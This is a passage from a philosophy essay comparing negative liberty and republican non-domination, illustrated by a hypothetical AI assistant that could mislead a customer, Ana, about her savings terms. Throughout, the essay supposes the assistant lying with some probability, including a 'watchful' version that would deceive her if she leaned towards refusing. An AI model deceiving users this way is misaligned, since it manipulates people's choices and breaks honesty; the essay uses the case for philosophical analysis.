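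The same small *q* affects many people when many use the assistant. Among a million customers in Ana's position, we should expect about 10,000 to hear the misdescription and about 3,500 more to say yes than if all had heard the plain terms. A defender of negative liberty can take this very seriously, though each customer still faced only a small risk.

The change in Ana's probability of saying yes is also a poor measure of how likely the assistant is to interfere. Suppose it uses the encouraging misdescription with probability 0.10 and the discouraging one with probability 0.07. The encouraging lies add 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.035 to the probability of a yes, and the discouraging ones subtract 0.07 × 0.50 = 0.035. Ana therefore says yes with probability 0.6, the same as if the assistant never lied, even though there is a 17 percent chance that it will lie to her. So someone who holds the negative-liberty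 view should consider the probability of the lie itself, not only how the lies change the number of people who agree.

### Flattery and luck

Pettit replied to Goodin and Jackson in *Freedom and Probability* (2008) by extending the doorkeeper argument to probabilities. He thinks that a person does not become free by ingratiating himself with someone powerful, or by having a powerful neighbour who happens to be kind, even though either can make interference improbable.

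The critics reply that, on their theory, people can't flatter their way to freedom. In the table of doorkeepers, a visitor facing the vindictive doorkeeper can be polite and get through, but he still can't both speak his mind and get through. Carter and Shnayderman therefore say that someone who avoids interference by currying favour is less free than she would be if nobody dominated her.

This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Pettit's objection. By the afternoon, the visitor who has been polite all morning will find the door open, while the visitor who was rude will probably find it shut. The liberal has to say that the polite visitor is now freer than the rude one. I doubt that this is as absurd as Pettit suggests, because the polite visitor can now do something the rude one can't. The liberal doesn't make the absurd claim that the polite visitor is as free as someone who never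 had to be polite.

The critics answer that a slave's luck tends to run out. The kindly master may change, sell the slave or die and leave him to a cruel heir. If each month brings a 1 percent chance that one of these things happens, the chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 percent. So even a slave who has suffered no interference yet is much less free than someone who isn't a slave.

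Carter and Shnayderman admit that one can describe a slave for whom this isn't true. His master would have to be extremely unlikely ever to interfere with him, sell him, or die without arranging his release. She would also, for some reason, have to refuse to release him now. They call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic", but accept that, other things being equal, such a slave could be virtually as free as anyone else.

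Kramer prefers a different example. He imagines a man who is strong enough to mistreat and exploit everyone around him, but who is a diffident recluse and firmly unwilling to do so. Nobody has to adjust their behaviour to what he wants. Kramer thinks it distorts the situation to say, as republicans must, that this man has severely curtailed his neighbours' freedom.

Most people will probably side with Pettit about the slave and with Kramer about the recluse, although both cases involve a great power that nobody is going to use. One difference is that the slave's master owns him, and the law will back the master. Another is that the recluse's neighbours have no dealings with him. Ana's case falls between these two. Nobody owns her, but a republican can fairly say that she depends on the assistant in a way that the neighbours don't depend on the recluse.

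### Goldwater's objection to the kindly master

Carter and Kramer grant Pettit that a master might never interfere with his slave, and then argue about probabilities. Goldwater thinks they concede too much. In his view, a master necessarily interferes with his slave, so ordinary negative liberty can explain why the slave is unfree without appealing to probability.

Prison walls interfere with a prisoner even while he sits still. If they interfered only when he pushed against them, he could free himself by not moving. Goldwater argues that enforced laws also interfere with the people who obey them. The kindly master's slave might want to leave, or to stop someone from selling his children. If he is free to do these things, he is no longer a slave, and if he isn't, someone or something is already interfering with him. Goldwater suspects that philosophers overlook this because they picture a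 slave who wants only what his master would allow, and so confuse a slave who is lucky to have a kind master with one who has learned to be content.

Goldwater makes the same argument about Nora. Pettit says that Torvald denies her nothing "within the accepted parameters of life as a banker's wife", and Goldwater replies that those parameters are the interference. If Nora had wanted to own property or get a divorce, the marriage laws of her time would have hindered her however much her husband doted on her.

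I think this seriously weakens the two standard examples. If slavery and nineteenth-century marriage laws constantly interfered with people, our reactions to the kindly master and to Torvald can't show what an unused power does by itself. Other examples still might. The law lets Ana refuse the assistant's service, and the restrained assistant wouldn't have stopped her. Unlike a wall, which has an actual disposition to keep people in, this assistant has no disposition to lie to her.

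Goldwater considers a prisoner surrounded by guards instead of walls. If the guards choose to let him go, they don't make him unfree, just as a cell with a gap in the bars wouldn't. By that reasoning, the restrained assistant doesn't make Ana unfree. But Goldwater also discusses domination outside the law, such as an employer's hold over a legally free employee, and says that his account could go either way. Whatever gives the employer this hold could itself count as a lasting interference. A republican could say the same of the assistant's ability to lie, but a theory that counts the mere ability to interfere as interference differs from the republican verdict on Ana only in wording.

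### Do the two theories agree in practice?

In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), Carter argues that the dispute makes little difference to how we judge actual people and societies. His "equivalent-judgements thesis" holds that two people who define freedom differently will still give very similar answers about who is freer than whom, whether someone's freedom has shrunk, or how freedom is distributed in a society. Carter allows that domination and probable interference might be distinct things that usually occur together, so he isn't claiming that the definitions are equivalent.

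There is good reason to expect them to occur together, because people with great power over others often use it, and it is hard to know in advance who won't. Kramer, quoted by Carter and Shnayderman, writes that for anyone who wants to make oppression less likely, "the best route will typically be to minimize the accumulation of such powers". A liberal who cares only about probabilities will therefore agree with a republican that we should abolish slavery, protect employees and limit what officials may do.

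Moen (2020), in *The Republican Dilemma*, finds that the thesis holds for Pettit's theory, because a state that gives people the protection Pettit requires also promotes their pure negative freedom. Moen thinks republicans could avoid this result only by counting fewer kinds of interference as a loss of freedom. They might, for example, stop objecting to interference that makes citizens more committed to defending one another's remaining freedoms. Those freedoms would then be more secure, but the state would have to shape people's preferences more than a society with many different ways of life could accept.

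Moen's finding is about what a state should promote. Two theories can agree on that and still differ about a particular person's freedom, as these do about the recluse's neighbours and about Ana when *q* is 0.01. Carter and Pettit also disagree about deception. If the bandit's gun is a toy and he would have let his victim walk away with her money, his threat closes off no combination of actions, so on Carter's account it doesn't reduce her overall freedom. Pettit counts the threat as interference whatever the bandit would have done next, because it misrepresents her options.

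The thesis is plausible for slavery, marriage and employment, where people can use force or the law against one another and where having a power is a fairly good guide to how likely someone is to use it. It is weakest in cases like Ana's, where someone has the power to deceive but is very unlikely to use it.

### Lowering the chance or removing the power

The disagreement matters in practice when a regulator has to decide how to spend money. Suppose a million people are about to use the assistant, which will lie to each of them with probability 0.01. The regulator can pay for further training, which would reduce this probability to 0.001 but leave the assistant just as able to deceive people. For the same price, the regulator can give half of these people an independent check that stops every misdescription before it reaches them.

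| What the regulator pays for | Customers whom the assistant can still deceive | Customers whom it deceives, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Training for the assistant | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| An independent check for half the customers | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| An independent check for everyone | 0 | 0 |

A regulator who cares about probable interference should choose the training, and one who cares about domination should choose the check for half the customers. Both would choose a check for every customer if it were affordable, because removing the assistant's power to deceive also removes any chance that it will.

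Doubt about *q* brings the liberal and the republican closer together. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the training will backfire and produce an assistant that lies half the time. The expected number of people it deceives is then 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 500,000, or about 26,000, and the check for half the customers becomes the better choice even for someone who counts only lies. Liberals who want to limit powers that nobody has yet abused often reason this way. Better evidence about the assistant could remove their reason for the limit, but the republican's would remain.

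They may also disagree about whom to protect first. Carter and Shnayderman compare two people living under the Patriot Act, which gave the US government wide powers after the attacks of September 2001. Joe is a white, middle-class Christian who works for an insurance company in South Dakota. Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. The liberal says that the Act reduces Musa's freedom much more than Joe's, because officials are much more likely to use it against him. Carter and Shnayderman direct the example at Christian List and Laura Valentini, who hold that the mere possibility of a constraint makes people unfree and so must say that the Act affects both men equally. Pettit could treat the two men differently, since his 2024 formula lets domination vary with how easily and how safely someone can interfere. If officials could detain Musa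 with less risk of an outcry, they dominate him more. It is less clear what Pettit should say if the only difference is how likely officials are to want to detain each man.

Finally, the negative-liberty view gives more weight to what people lose when someone removes a power. Carter and Shnayderman point out that if nobody could get a knife, we would all be slightly safer from stabbing but unable to do the many harmless things that require one. An assistant that could never misdescribe an account might likewise be unable to summarise one in terms Ana could follow. If the chance of a lie were one in a million, a liberal could reasonably tell her to keep the summaries and accept that the assistant has the power to lie.

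## Which unused powers count

Ana's oldest friend could mislead her about her savings at least as easily as the assistant could, since Ana believes almost anything this friend tells her about money. Half a dozen neighbours could also block her front door and stop her from reaching the bank. A liberal who judges freedom by how likely interference is needn't worry much about either case, because the friend and the neighbours are very unlikely to do these things. Republicans can't give that answer, but if every power that someone could use at will makes other people unfree, it is hard to see how anyone could be free.

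### Simpson's impossibility argument

Simpson argues that nobody is free from domination. He imagines three masters who share a slave. None of them can interfere with him alone, but any two can together. Suppose one master is eager to interfere, while the other two are kind and refuse to help her. Each kind master dominates the slave, because she only has to change her mind and join the eager one. If all three are kind, two would have to change their minds instead of one, but the slave still has reason to stay on good terms with them all, and only their goodwill protects him. Simpson concludes that the three masters dominate him together.

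Simpson makes the same point with a more realistic case. A young Dalit, a member of the group that Indian villagers once called untouchable, draws water from a well that the upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker, but an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to join him in an attack. Simpson then imagines that every villager has sincerely rejected caste, and the young man draws his water without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and Pettit doesn't accept convictions as a check on power. So a consistent republican has to say that the villagers still dominate the young man.

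Republicans could reply that domination requires an agent who can decide to interfere, such as a person, a company or a state, and that a scattering of villagers isn't one. Simpson's answer is that they can't afford this reply, because they need unorganised groups to have powers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is free only if nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with her, and the holder's own goodwill doesn't count as control.
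2. She needs a state to protect her from other people, and a state strong enough to do that can also interfere with her.
3. The state therefore dominates her unless the citizens can resist it, in the last resort by revolution.
4. No citizen can do this alone, and the citizens are not an organised agent with a single will. They can resist only in the sense that they would succeed if enough of them acted together.
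5. So a group can have a power merely because its members would succeed if they acted together.
6. In that sense, there are always enough people around her to overpower her, whatever the law says.
7. Only their own goodwill holds them back, since any protector would have to be another group of people with the same power.
8. These people therefore dominate her, and the same is true of everyone else.

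Kings and generals are in the same position, because people can combine against them too. A republican who rejects step 5 also seems to have to deny that citizens have the power to resist the state, in which case the state dominates everybody.

Simpson supports step 5 with an example of Pettit's in which holiday-makers form a human chain to rescue a swimmer. Before anyone has linked arms, somebody shouts, "Can we save him?" The answer "no" would be wrong, even though nobody on the beach can save him alone. The philosopher Niko Kolodny had suggested a test on the republicans' behalf, without endorsing it himself, under which an agent has the power to interfere if interference would follow when that agent willed it and everyone else's will stayed the same. By that test, nobody on the beach has the power to rescue the swimmer, so Simpson rejects it. Simpson adds a test for groups, under which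 a group has the power to do something if its members would succeed when they all willed to act together and everyone else's will stayed the same.

Simpson concludes that republicans should stop demanding external checks on every power, because anyone who lives among other people has to rely on some of them to be decent, and people who restrain themselves firmly enough do not threaten anyone's freedom. He points out that older republicans already thought civic virtue was necessary for liberty. His view means giving up the republican claim that even a sufficiently principled master makes his slave unfree, but he is sympathetic to critics who say that the real wrong in that case is the slave's lower status.

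### What a group needs before it has a power

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) reject only the claim in step 5. They agree that if it took as little for a group to have a power as Simpson supposes, domination would be inescapable and self-restraint wouldn't remove it.

Lovett and Pettit describe a woman who jogs through the same park every evening. Any two of the people who live along her route could attack her successfully if they acted together, but none of them could do it alone. If 200 people live there, she passes 19,900 such pairs. To make the case harder for their own view, Lovett and Pettit suppose that two of these people, B and C, want to attack her and would welcome a partner. B and C still can't do it yet, because neither knows what the other wants and they have no time or place to meet. B can't easily ask around either, since in a healthy society most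 of the people he asked would be appalled.

Lovett and Pettit therefore add a condition to the definition of domination. A group has the power to interfere only if it is a *capable team*. Its members must be in a position where, if they all came to want to interfere, they would all know it, know that the others knew it, and have an obvious way to do it. The holiday-makers on the beach meet this condition because they can see one another, the swimmer and what needs doing, but B and C do not meet it.

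Some crowds' unused power does count as domination. Lovett and Pettit imagine a Black customer who walks into a café in a southern American state in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells him to get out, the rest will back that person up. The white customers dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace. Simpson, who wrote his paper in Ahmedabad, an Indian city marked by anti-Muslim riots, remarked that people in rich, stable countries find it hard to imagine how easily crowds form. Lovett and Pettit quote this and agree, but they take it to show how much good government can achieve.

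The condition also explains how citizens could control a government without dominating one another. In a healthy democracy, citizens can be relied on to support someone who protests against an attempt to cancel elections, and to oppose someone who tries to raise a mob against a neighbour. They are a capable team for defending elections but not for attacking a neighbour, so step 6 does not follow from step 4.

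It works less well for the three kind masters, who know one another and could quickly agree on a plan. Lovett and Pettit say that the masters don't dominate the slave unless they already satisfy the condition. But they admit that the slave may still have good reason to fear the masters and defer to them, because the masters might so easily come to satisfy it. This is awkward for Pettit, whose objection to the doorkeeper was that a free person shouldn't have to keep the powerful happy. The slave has to keep three masters happy, although on this account they don't yet dominate him.

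Pettit has since defended the distinction in other words. It may be possible *for* someone to interfere with you, or it may only be possible *that* someone will gain the power to do so. You should worry in proportion to the risk in both cases, but in the first you can also object that someone already has power over you, however unlikely they are to use it. Kolodny calls republicans "possibilists" who worry about what happens in other possible worlds. Pettit replies that having a power is a fact about the actual world.

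Pettit adds that people who don't know they have the means to interfere do not yet have a power of interference. Kolodny had objected that such ignorance is hardly an external constraint, and that these people will probably find out. Pettit thinks the first point is irrelevant. He grants the second, but says it makes domination likely, not yet actual. His older view gives him some support, since it allowed checks that keep the holder from seeing interference as an option. But ignorance is a weak check, because an overheard remark could end it.

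### Motives that nobody needs to consider

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, think that a group can lack a power even when its members know exactly what the others want. On their account, a group can frustrate someone's choice only if its members would do so if each wanted to and cared enough.

They show the difference with a simple game. Two people want to stop someone from entering a restaurant and will succeed only if both take part. Suppose each loses 1 by taking part and gains 5 if they succeed. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

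| | The other takes part | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part | 4 | −1 |
| Stays out | 0 | 0 |

Each does best by doing whatever he expects the other to do. If they expect each other to take part, both will, and they have a power over the person at the door. If they expect each other to stay out, both will, even though they could succeed together. Raising the value of success, even from 5 to 500, doesn't change this, because acting alone still yields −1.

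Ingham and Lovett use this to distinguish two versions of the Dalit's case. If the villagers all believe that everyone has rejected caste, a villager who privately came to support it again would expect no help enforcing it and do nothing, so the villagers have no power over the young Dalit. But if everyone knows that people in the area usually join in to enforce caste rules, the villagers at the well dominate him, even if they have all privately rejected caste.

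This answers Simpson better than it may seem to. In the village that has rejected caste, conscience and an external check both restrain each villager, since he would expect the others not to join him. But that expectation is reasonable because of the others' convictions. Ingham and Lovett's account also requires citizens who care enough about the law to act against officials who break it. So Simpson seems right that freedom depends on a good deal of virtue in other people, though it doesn't follow that each person is at their mercy.

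Coordination problems can't explain why a single person doesn't dominate others, since a single person has nobody to coordinate with. A man could lock his roommate in the house if he didn't mind going to prison for it. If republicans counted every motive that a person could conceivably have, every roommate would be a master. Ingham and Lovett therefore add that a power dominates only if some of the motives that would lead its holder to use it are not *ignorable*. A motive is ignorable if nothing of practical importance would change were it to become common knowledge that the holder doesn't have it. (Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

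Everyone already behaves as if the roommate isn't willing to go to prison to keep someone indoors, so his unwillingness is an ignorable motive. A slave owner only has to cross a hot lawn and speak to his foreman to use his power. If everyone learned that he would never take the trouble, his slave could stop trying to please him, so the owner's reluctance is not an ignorable motive.

Ingham and Lovett's best example is a husband with the legal power to forbid his wife to work. She may be certain that he never will, but employers who aren't certain have little reason to recruit her, so she has less reason to train for a job. If his restraint became common knowledge, she and the employers would act differently. He therefore dominates her, even if she is certain that he won't interfere.

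This test stops the republican view from making everyone unfree, and unlike the capable-team condition, it covers people who can interfere alone. But it relies on what people take for granted, and they can be wrong. Suppose the people of one town trust their only financial adviser so much that nobody checks his figures or asks for a second opinion. Learning that he would never cheat them would change nothing, so his power to cheat is harmless by this test. People in the next town constantly suspect their equally powerful adviser. They would relax if they learned the same about him, so by this test he dominates them. The test therefore implies that the gullible town is freer, which is odd. Somebody is usually wary of violence or of a husband's legal powers, but a power to deceive works best when nobody is wary of it.

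One repair would be to ask what people are justified in taking for granted. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, suggests something similar about members of racial and sexual minorities who fear rogue police officers or harassers. Laborde argues that, in some circumstances, whether they are unfree can depend on what belief about the risk is warranted. With this repair, blind trust would no longer make a power harmless, but freedom would depend on some of the probabilities that republicans wanted to exclude.

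### A general with a hobby

Gerald Gaus imagined an ex-Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order throughout the 1990s as a hobby, never meaning to fire them. Gaus found it absurd that his own freedom should have increased when the general gave the missiles up, since he had never heard of the man.

In *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, Bryan (2021) accepts the conclusion that Gaus found absurd. The general can launch the missiles now, so his power is actual, unlike the power of people who might one day form a mob. Bryan counts a remote threat only if someone can carry it out intentionally, it endangers people's standing as citizens, and it is possible without some wild change in human nature or society. The general's threat meets all three conditions.

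Some republicans would exclude him because he has no dealings with the people he could kill. They think one agent can dominate another only if they take each other into account when deciding what to do. Bryan replies that people can manipulate others who are unaware of it. Petroni (2023), in *Sob o governo dos outros*, gives a narrower version of the standard republican view, which requires both sides to know about the power. That requirement would exclude most powers to deceive, since a person who knows that someone can fool her is already on her guard. In his latest paper, Pettit sides with Bryan, holding that someone who finds out only afterwards that another person had power over her basic liberties was unfree at the time.

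Bryan mainly suggests treating such cases as a test of institutions. The general has his power because officials regulated nuclear materials badly, nobody kept track of old weapons, and some countries lacked defences against missiles. Bryan applies the same reasoning to the oil producers' organisation OPEC, which another critic, Paul Sagar, had used to ridicule the republican view. If OPEC or Google can harm people worldwide without effective competition or regulation to restrain it, Bryan thinks republicans should say that it makes those people less free and look for a remedy.

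This makes it easier to accept the conclusion that many people are somewhat unfree, because each source of unfreedom has a possible remedy. It doesn't really answer Gaus, who could agree that someone should have secured the missiles because they might have killed many people. Finding a gap in the institutions doesn't settle whether it made Gaus less free. Bryan also admits that the remedy has a drawback. If constitutions and treaties fix ever more protections in advance, citizens can decide less for themselves, and on the republican view a state they can't direct dominates them.

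### The mugger in the park

Another way to shorten the list of dominators is to leave out people who merely have an opportunity to interfere. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, begins by asking when an armed mugger in a park starts to dominate anyone. If he does so only when he points his gun at someone, domination is no different from interference. If he does so as soon as he arrives with the gun, he dominates every visitor he could shoot, including a man sunbathing on the grass who hasn't noticed him.

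Pettit would say that the mugger dominates only the people he has noticed and could attack now. Gädeke thinks this restriction doesn't go far enough, and proposes that domination always needs backing from social norms and practices. Consider a rapist who targets a woman in a society that treats men and women as equals. He needs luck to get away with it, because anyone who comes along will stop him and a court will punish him. In a sexist society where the police are indifferent and courts almost never convict, he can get away with it whoever comes along. Gädeke calls the people who keep such norms going *peripheral agents*. They don't dominate the woman themselves, but he couldn't dominate her without them.

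Whether the mugger dominates anybody depends on the society. If the courts protect everyone equally, he is dangerous but dominates nobody. If people tolerate the mugging of women but punish the mugging of men, he dominates the women he has noticed but none of the men, even though he could shoot any of the men. A woman he hasn't noticed is still worse off than the men. Gädeke calls her condition *systemic domination*, meaning that she lacks standing under the prevailing norms even when no particular man has power over her.

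Gädeke's view that a mugger doesn't dominate his victim seems counterintuitive when he is holding a gun. Pettit still holds that he does dominate her, and Lovett and Pettit call this opportunistic domination. Gädeke doesn't deny that the victim loses freedom of choice, but argues that she keeps her status as a free person because her society will take her side. Gädeke also has a good argument for not counting criminal opportunities as domination. Institutions can make crimes less likely, but they can't remove every opportunity to commit them. If such opportunities count as domination, then protecting people from domination means making interference unlikely, which is what defenders of negative liberty already wanted.

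Kidnapping is a harder case for this account. A man who keeps someone in his cellar for ten years has much more than a passing opportunity. Gädeke suggests asking why no neighbour noticed and why the police failed to respond, but the answer might be that the kidnapper was careful. Gädeke also sets aside the case of a deity or an alien strong enough to dominate people without any social support, arguing that domination is a practice among humans.

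### Kolodny: inferiority instead of unfreedom

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that opposition to social hierarchy drives much of politics, including convictions that people usually defend by appealing to freedom or fairness. He doubts that people's complaints are really about freedom. His main conjecture, as he states it in a short piece about the book, is that there is an objection to hierarchy "that cannot be explained in other terms" (Kolodny 2024).

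On this view, the kindly master wrongs his slave by being his superior. One person can be another's inferior because the other has more power over him, has more power over third parties, or enjoys higher regard without deserving it. What Kolodny calls *tempering factors* can make such a difference harmless, or at least less bad. It matters less if it is brief, if it covers only a small part of life, if the weaker person can easily leave, or if the two are equals in some deeper way. Slavery and caste have none of these factors.

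This avoids Simpson's problem, because a crowd of strangers who could overpower Ana, but never think of doing so, doesn't rank above her. It also suggests why the question of unused powers has been so hard to settle. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of two others, a wish to be safe from invasion and an objection to hierarchy. Republicans who stress safety have to worry about every possible attacker. In Kolodny's view, those who stress status, as Gädeke does, are now objecting to hierarchy rather than domination.

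Kolodny also describes a hierarchy that involves no difference in power. Suppose the law prescribes harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting Black people, but both deter equally well. Black people would be as safe as white people, yet they would have an obvious complaint.

Pettit agrees that this inferiority is bad, but thinks it is grounds for a separate complaint. People who live under a master will object first to being at his mercy, and only then to ranking below him. Pettit also points out that, on Kolodny's account, there is subordination only if the stronger person uses or welcomes the power, or the weaker person submits to it. So a master could presumably end the subordination by renouncing his power in spirit while keeping it in law, and a power that nobody knows about would not subordinate anyone. On Kolodny's account, Ana has no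 complaint about her standing if she has no idea that the assistant could mislead her and it neither uses nor welcomes that power. She does have one if the assistant lies and leaves her with a worse choice than she was entitled to.

### Three persuaders

We can compare these accounts by giving Ana three different advisers. Each could mislead her about her savings without her noticing, but each tells her the truth.

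- The *friend* is charming, and Ana has trusted her for twenty years.
- The *trickster* is a stranger who started talking to Ana in order to cheat her. He took a liking to her, gave her honest advice and will never see her again.
- The *assistant* is the one from the earlier examples, and millions of people now depend on it for decisions like this one.

None of these philosophers discusses the three cases, so the table applies what they say about other cases. For Kolodny the question is whether Ana is an inferior, and for everyone else it is whether the adviser's unused power makes her unfree.

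| View | Friend | Trickster | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson | No, if her scruples are firm | Yes, since only a whim held him back | Depends how firm its restraint is |
| Lovett and Pettit | Yes, in this one choice | Yes, for a few minutes | Yes, unless others control what it can tell her |
| Ingham and Lovett | No, because the motive is ignorable | Probably yes, because people take care with strangers | Yes, if anyone would act differently on learning that it never lies |
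| Bryan | Probably not, because her standing as a citizen is safe | Only if the law against fraud is weak | Yes, if neither regulation nor competition restrains it |
| Gädeke | No | No, if the courts punish fraud | Yes, if social practices back its power |
| Kolodny | No, because they are equals | No, because the encounter is brief | Not to the assistant, but perhaps to the people who run it |

The friend is the most awkward case for Pettit. She acts alone, so the capable-team condition doesn't apply to her. Pettit allows that social norms and the fear of ostracism can hold a powerful person back, but they won't deter someone whose lie will never be discovered. On his account, if the friend doesn't realise how completely Ana trusts her, she has no power over Ana yet. Once she does realise it, she dominates Ana in this choice, even if nothing else about their friendship changes. Pettit can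 add that Ana keeps her status as a free person despite one dominated choice. Ingham and Lovett reach the more natural verdict, that the friend is harmless, but by their test a false friend whom everybody trusted would also count as harmless.

Pettit and Gädeke disagree about the trickster because they disagree about what a theory of domination is for. Pettit wants to describe Ana's position during the conversation, when she was at the trickster's mercy. Gädeke wants to identify people whom society has made vulnerable, and thinks that counting every crook as a dominator would obscure these people. A republican could reasonably keep both descriptions, and say that the trickster dominated Ana's choice without making her any less a free person.

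Most of these views judge the assistant to be worse than the friend, but for different reasons. For Pettit, the assistant's millions of other users make no difference to Ana's own freedom, since each of them is subject to the same power separately. They do affect how easily anyone could use that power on a large scale. To act as a mob, Ana's neighbours would have to find willing members and agree on a plan. These coordination problems protect her from them but not from the assistant, because a single system can conduct a million conversations without recruiting anybody.

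On Gädeke's theory, the number of users matters in another way. Banks, employers and relatives may come to treat the assistant's summary of an account as the correct one. If so, they would be acting as peripheral agents, and disputing the summary would not help Ana. The assistant would then have the kind of social backing that the trickster lacks, although a theory limited to humans would have to assign the power to the people behind the system. Kolodny would look for those people too. He thinks that only human beings can rank above or below one another, so Ana can't be the inferior of a piece of software, or even of the company that owns it.

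Ingham and Lovett's remarks on markets suggest competition as a remedy. A monopolist who disapproved of what a customer bought could refuse to sell to her, but in a perfectly competitive market no firm has this power, because she would go elsewhere. Similarly, Ana might be safer with twenty rival assistants than with one. But customers leave an expensive shop because they can see its prices, and Ana won't leave an assistant over a lie she doesn't notice. Rivals protect her only if she asks more than one and they don't all mislead her in the same way.

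## Whether consent makes the power acceptable

Suppose that before Ana's first conversation with the assistant, its developer truthfully warns her in a notice that it could mislead her without her realizing. She ticks a box to accept this. People can't usually object to what they have agreed to, so she may seem to have nothing to complain about.

We can ask whether Ana's tick stops the assistant's power from dominating her, and also whether her later agreement to let it manage her savings is *valid*, meaning that it gives the assistant moral permission to do so. The answers can differ, because someone can validly consent to an arrangement that leaves them unfree.

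### Agreeing to a power and keeping control of it

A maxim of Roman law holds that nobody wrongs a willing person. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit, 2019) uses the contract of slavery to argue that this maxim does not show that consent prevents domination. Such contracts had a marginal place in ancient Rome. A foreigner who wanted to live there might agree, more or less voluntarily, to become the slave of someone who would take him. He got what he had agreed to, but from then on he was at his master's mercy like any other slave, and his agreement did nothing to restrain the master.

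Pettit adds that the maxim is most naturally about injuries that people do on purpose, whereas someone can dominate another person without wanting any power over them. So even if the contract means that the master doesn't wrong the foreigner by enslaving him, it doesn't follow that the foreigner is free. (People who sign such contracts are often desperate. Pettit wants welfare laws partly so that nobody can use another person's need to extract a contract that would probably leave them dominated.)

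The locked drinks cabinet also starts with consent but ends differently. In Schmidt's version (*The Power to Nudge*, 2017), the cabinet holds candy, and a woman who wants to eat less sugar gives her partner the key on the same condition, that he return it only at 24 hours' notice. Here too, he doesn't dominate her by refusing to return it sooner. Pettit has a similar example, in which someone who keeps taking weekend trips abroad that he can't afford gives a friend his passport, to be returned only at a week's notice.

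Schmidt uses the cabinet to distinguish controlling a power from consenting to it and then losing all further control. The woman still controls the power because she can have the key tomorrow if she asks for it today, whereas the foreigner had a say only on the day he signed.

The length of the notice therefore matters. If the woman had agreed to thirty years instead of 24 hours, her partner would still be following her instructions, but she might ask for her key at 30 and get it at 60, and her position would then be much like the foreigner's. We need to know both whether the person subject to a power once set its terms and how long the holder can carry on after that person wants them to stop. In the three original examples, the holder can carry on for a day, a week and a lifetime.

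The cabinet example also assumes that the woman has some recourse if her partner keeps the key. If he returns it only because he is decent, she depends on his goodwill, which Pettit doesn't accept as a form of control. The arrangement seems harmless because she could call a locksmith or buy more candy, just as the traveller could report his passport missing. Even this model case of a power controlled by agreement relies on external checks, because something other than the promise has to make the partner keep to its terms.

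Political philosophers have long disagreed about how much control people should keep over a power they consent to. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau all imagined individuals unanimously agreeing to accept majority rule. As Pettit summarises them, Hobbes allowed the majority to hand its sovereignty to a king or a committee. Locke thought the people could take it back if most of them rose up against the ruler. Rousseau thought they should never hand it over. Hobbes's subjects are in roughly the foreigner's position, while Locke's keep a claim to the key, though they may need a revolution to recover it.

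One might reply that Ana renews her consent every day she leaves the application open, since she can close it whenever she likes. Pettit takes this idea more seriously than consent at the start. If workers could leave any job for another without loss, they would stay only because they continued to consent, and some republicans conclude that no employer would then dominate them. Pettit objects that workers usually lose something by leaving, and that leaving doesn't help if every other employer has the same power. The difficulty is worse for citizens, because the right to leave one country doesn't include the right to enter another.

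Ana would lose almost nothing by leaving, so in this respect she is better off than the worker and the woman who has to wait a day for her key. But unlike the woman, who knows when her partner has refused her, Ana won't know if the assistant misleads her, so she won't know when to leave.

This matters because people often control a power without doing anything. Schmidt compares such *reserve control* to riding a horse that may wander where it likes. The rider is still in control because she would pull on the reins if she came to want the horse to go a particular way. (The rider here stands for the person who keeps a master in check, not for the master, as in Pettit's earlier example.) A rider who has fallen asleep still holds the reins but doesn't control where the horse goes. Ana is in much the same position once she has ticked the box, which is why Schmidt would require transparency as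 well as democratic control.

Being delighted with the assistant would not protect Ana's freedom either, because on Pettit's account even a welcome hindrance reduces a person's freedom unless it is subject to that person's own will. Even if the foreigner welcomes everything his master does, his master could do the opposite tomorrow.

### Whether Ana's yes gives permission

Ana's tick therefore doesn't end the domination. Her yes might still be valid, and there are three main views about whether it is.

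Perhaps Ana's consent is valid simply because nothing interfered with it. It passes the ordinary tests, although philosophers disagree about which threats invalidate consent. Dougherty reports that Alexander and Wertheimer think the threatened sanction must infringe a right, while Owens thinks the person who obtains the consent must wrong the person who gives it by the way they obtain it. This disagreement doesn't affect Ana's case, because the restrained assistant, which could deceive her but wouldn't, made no threat and obtained her consent by telling her the truth.

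Another advantage of this view is that an honest asker can still get permission. If the mere ability to deceive Ana invalidated her consent, the assistant could never get her permission, however carefully it explained the terms. Ana would lose out too, because she could no longer authorise help from anyone clever enough to fool her.

If consent is valid whenever nothing actually interferes with it, then Ana's yes to the watchful assistant is valid too, since that assistant also told her the truth, even though it would have lied if she had leaned towards no. That is hard to accept, because a patient's signature would mean very little if the surgeon had been ready to trick her into signing anyway. The natural fix is to require also that the person could have refused. Ana could have refused the restrained assistant but not the watchful one, so only her yes to the restrained assistant is valid.

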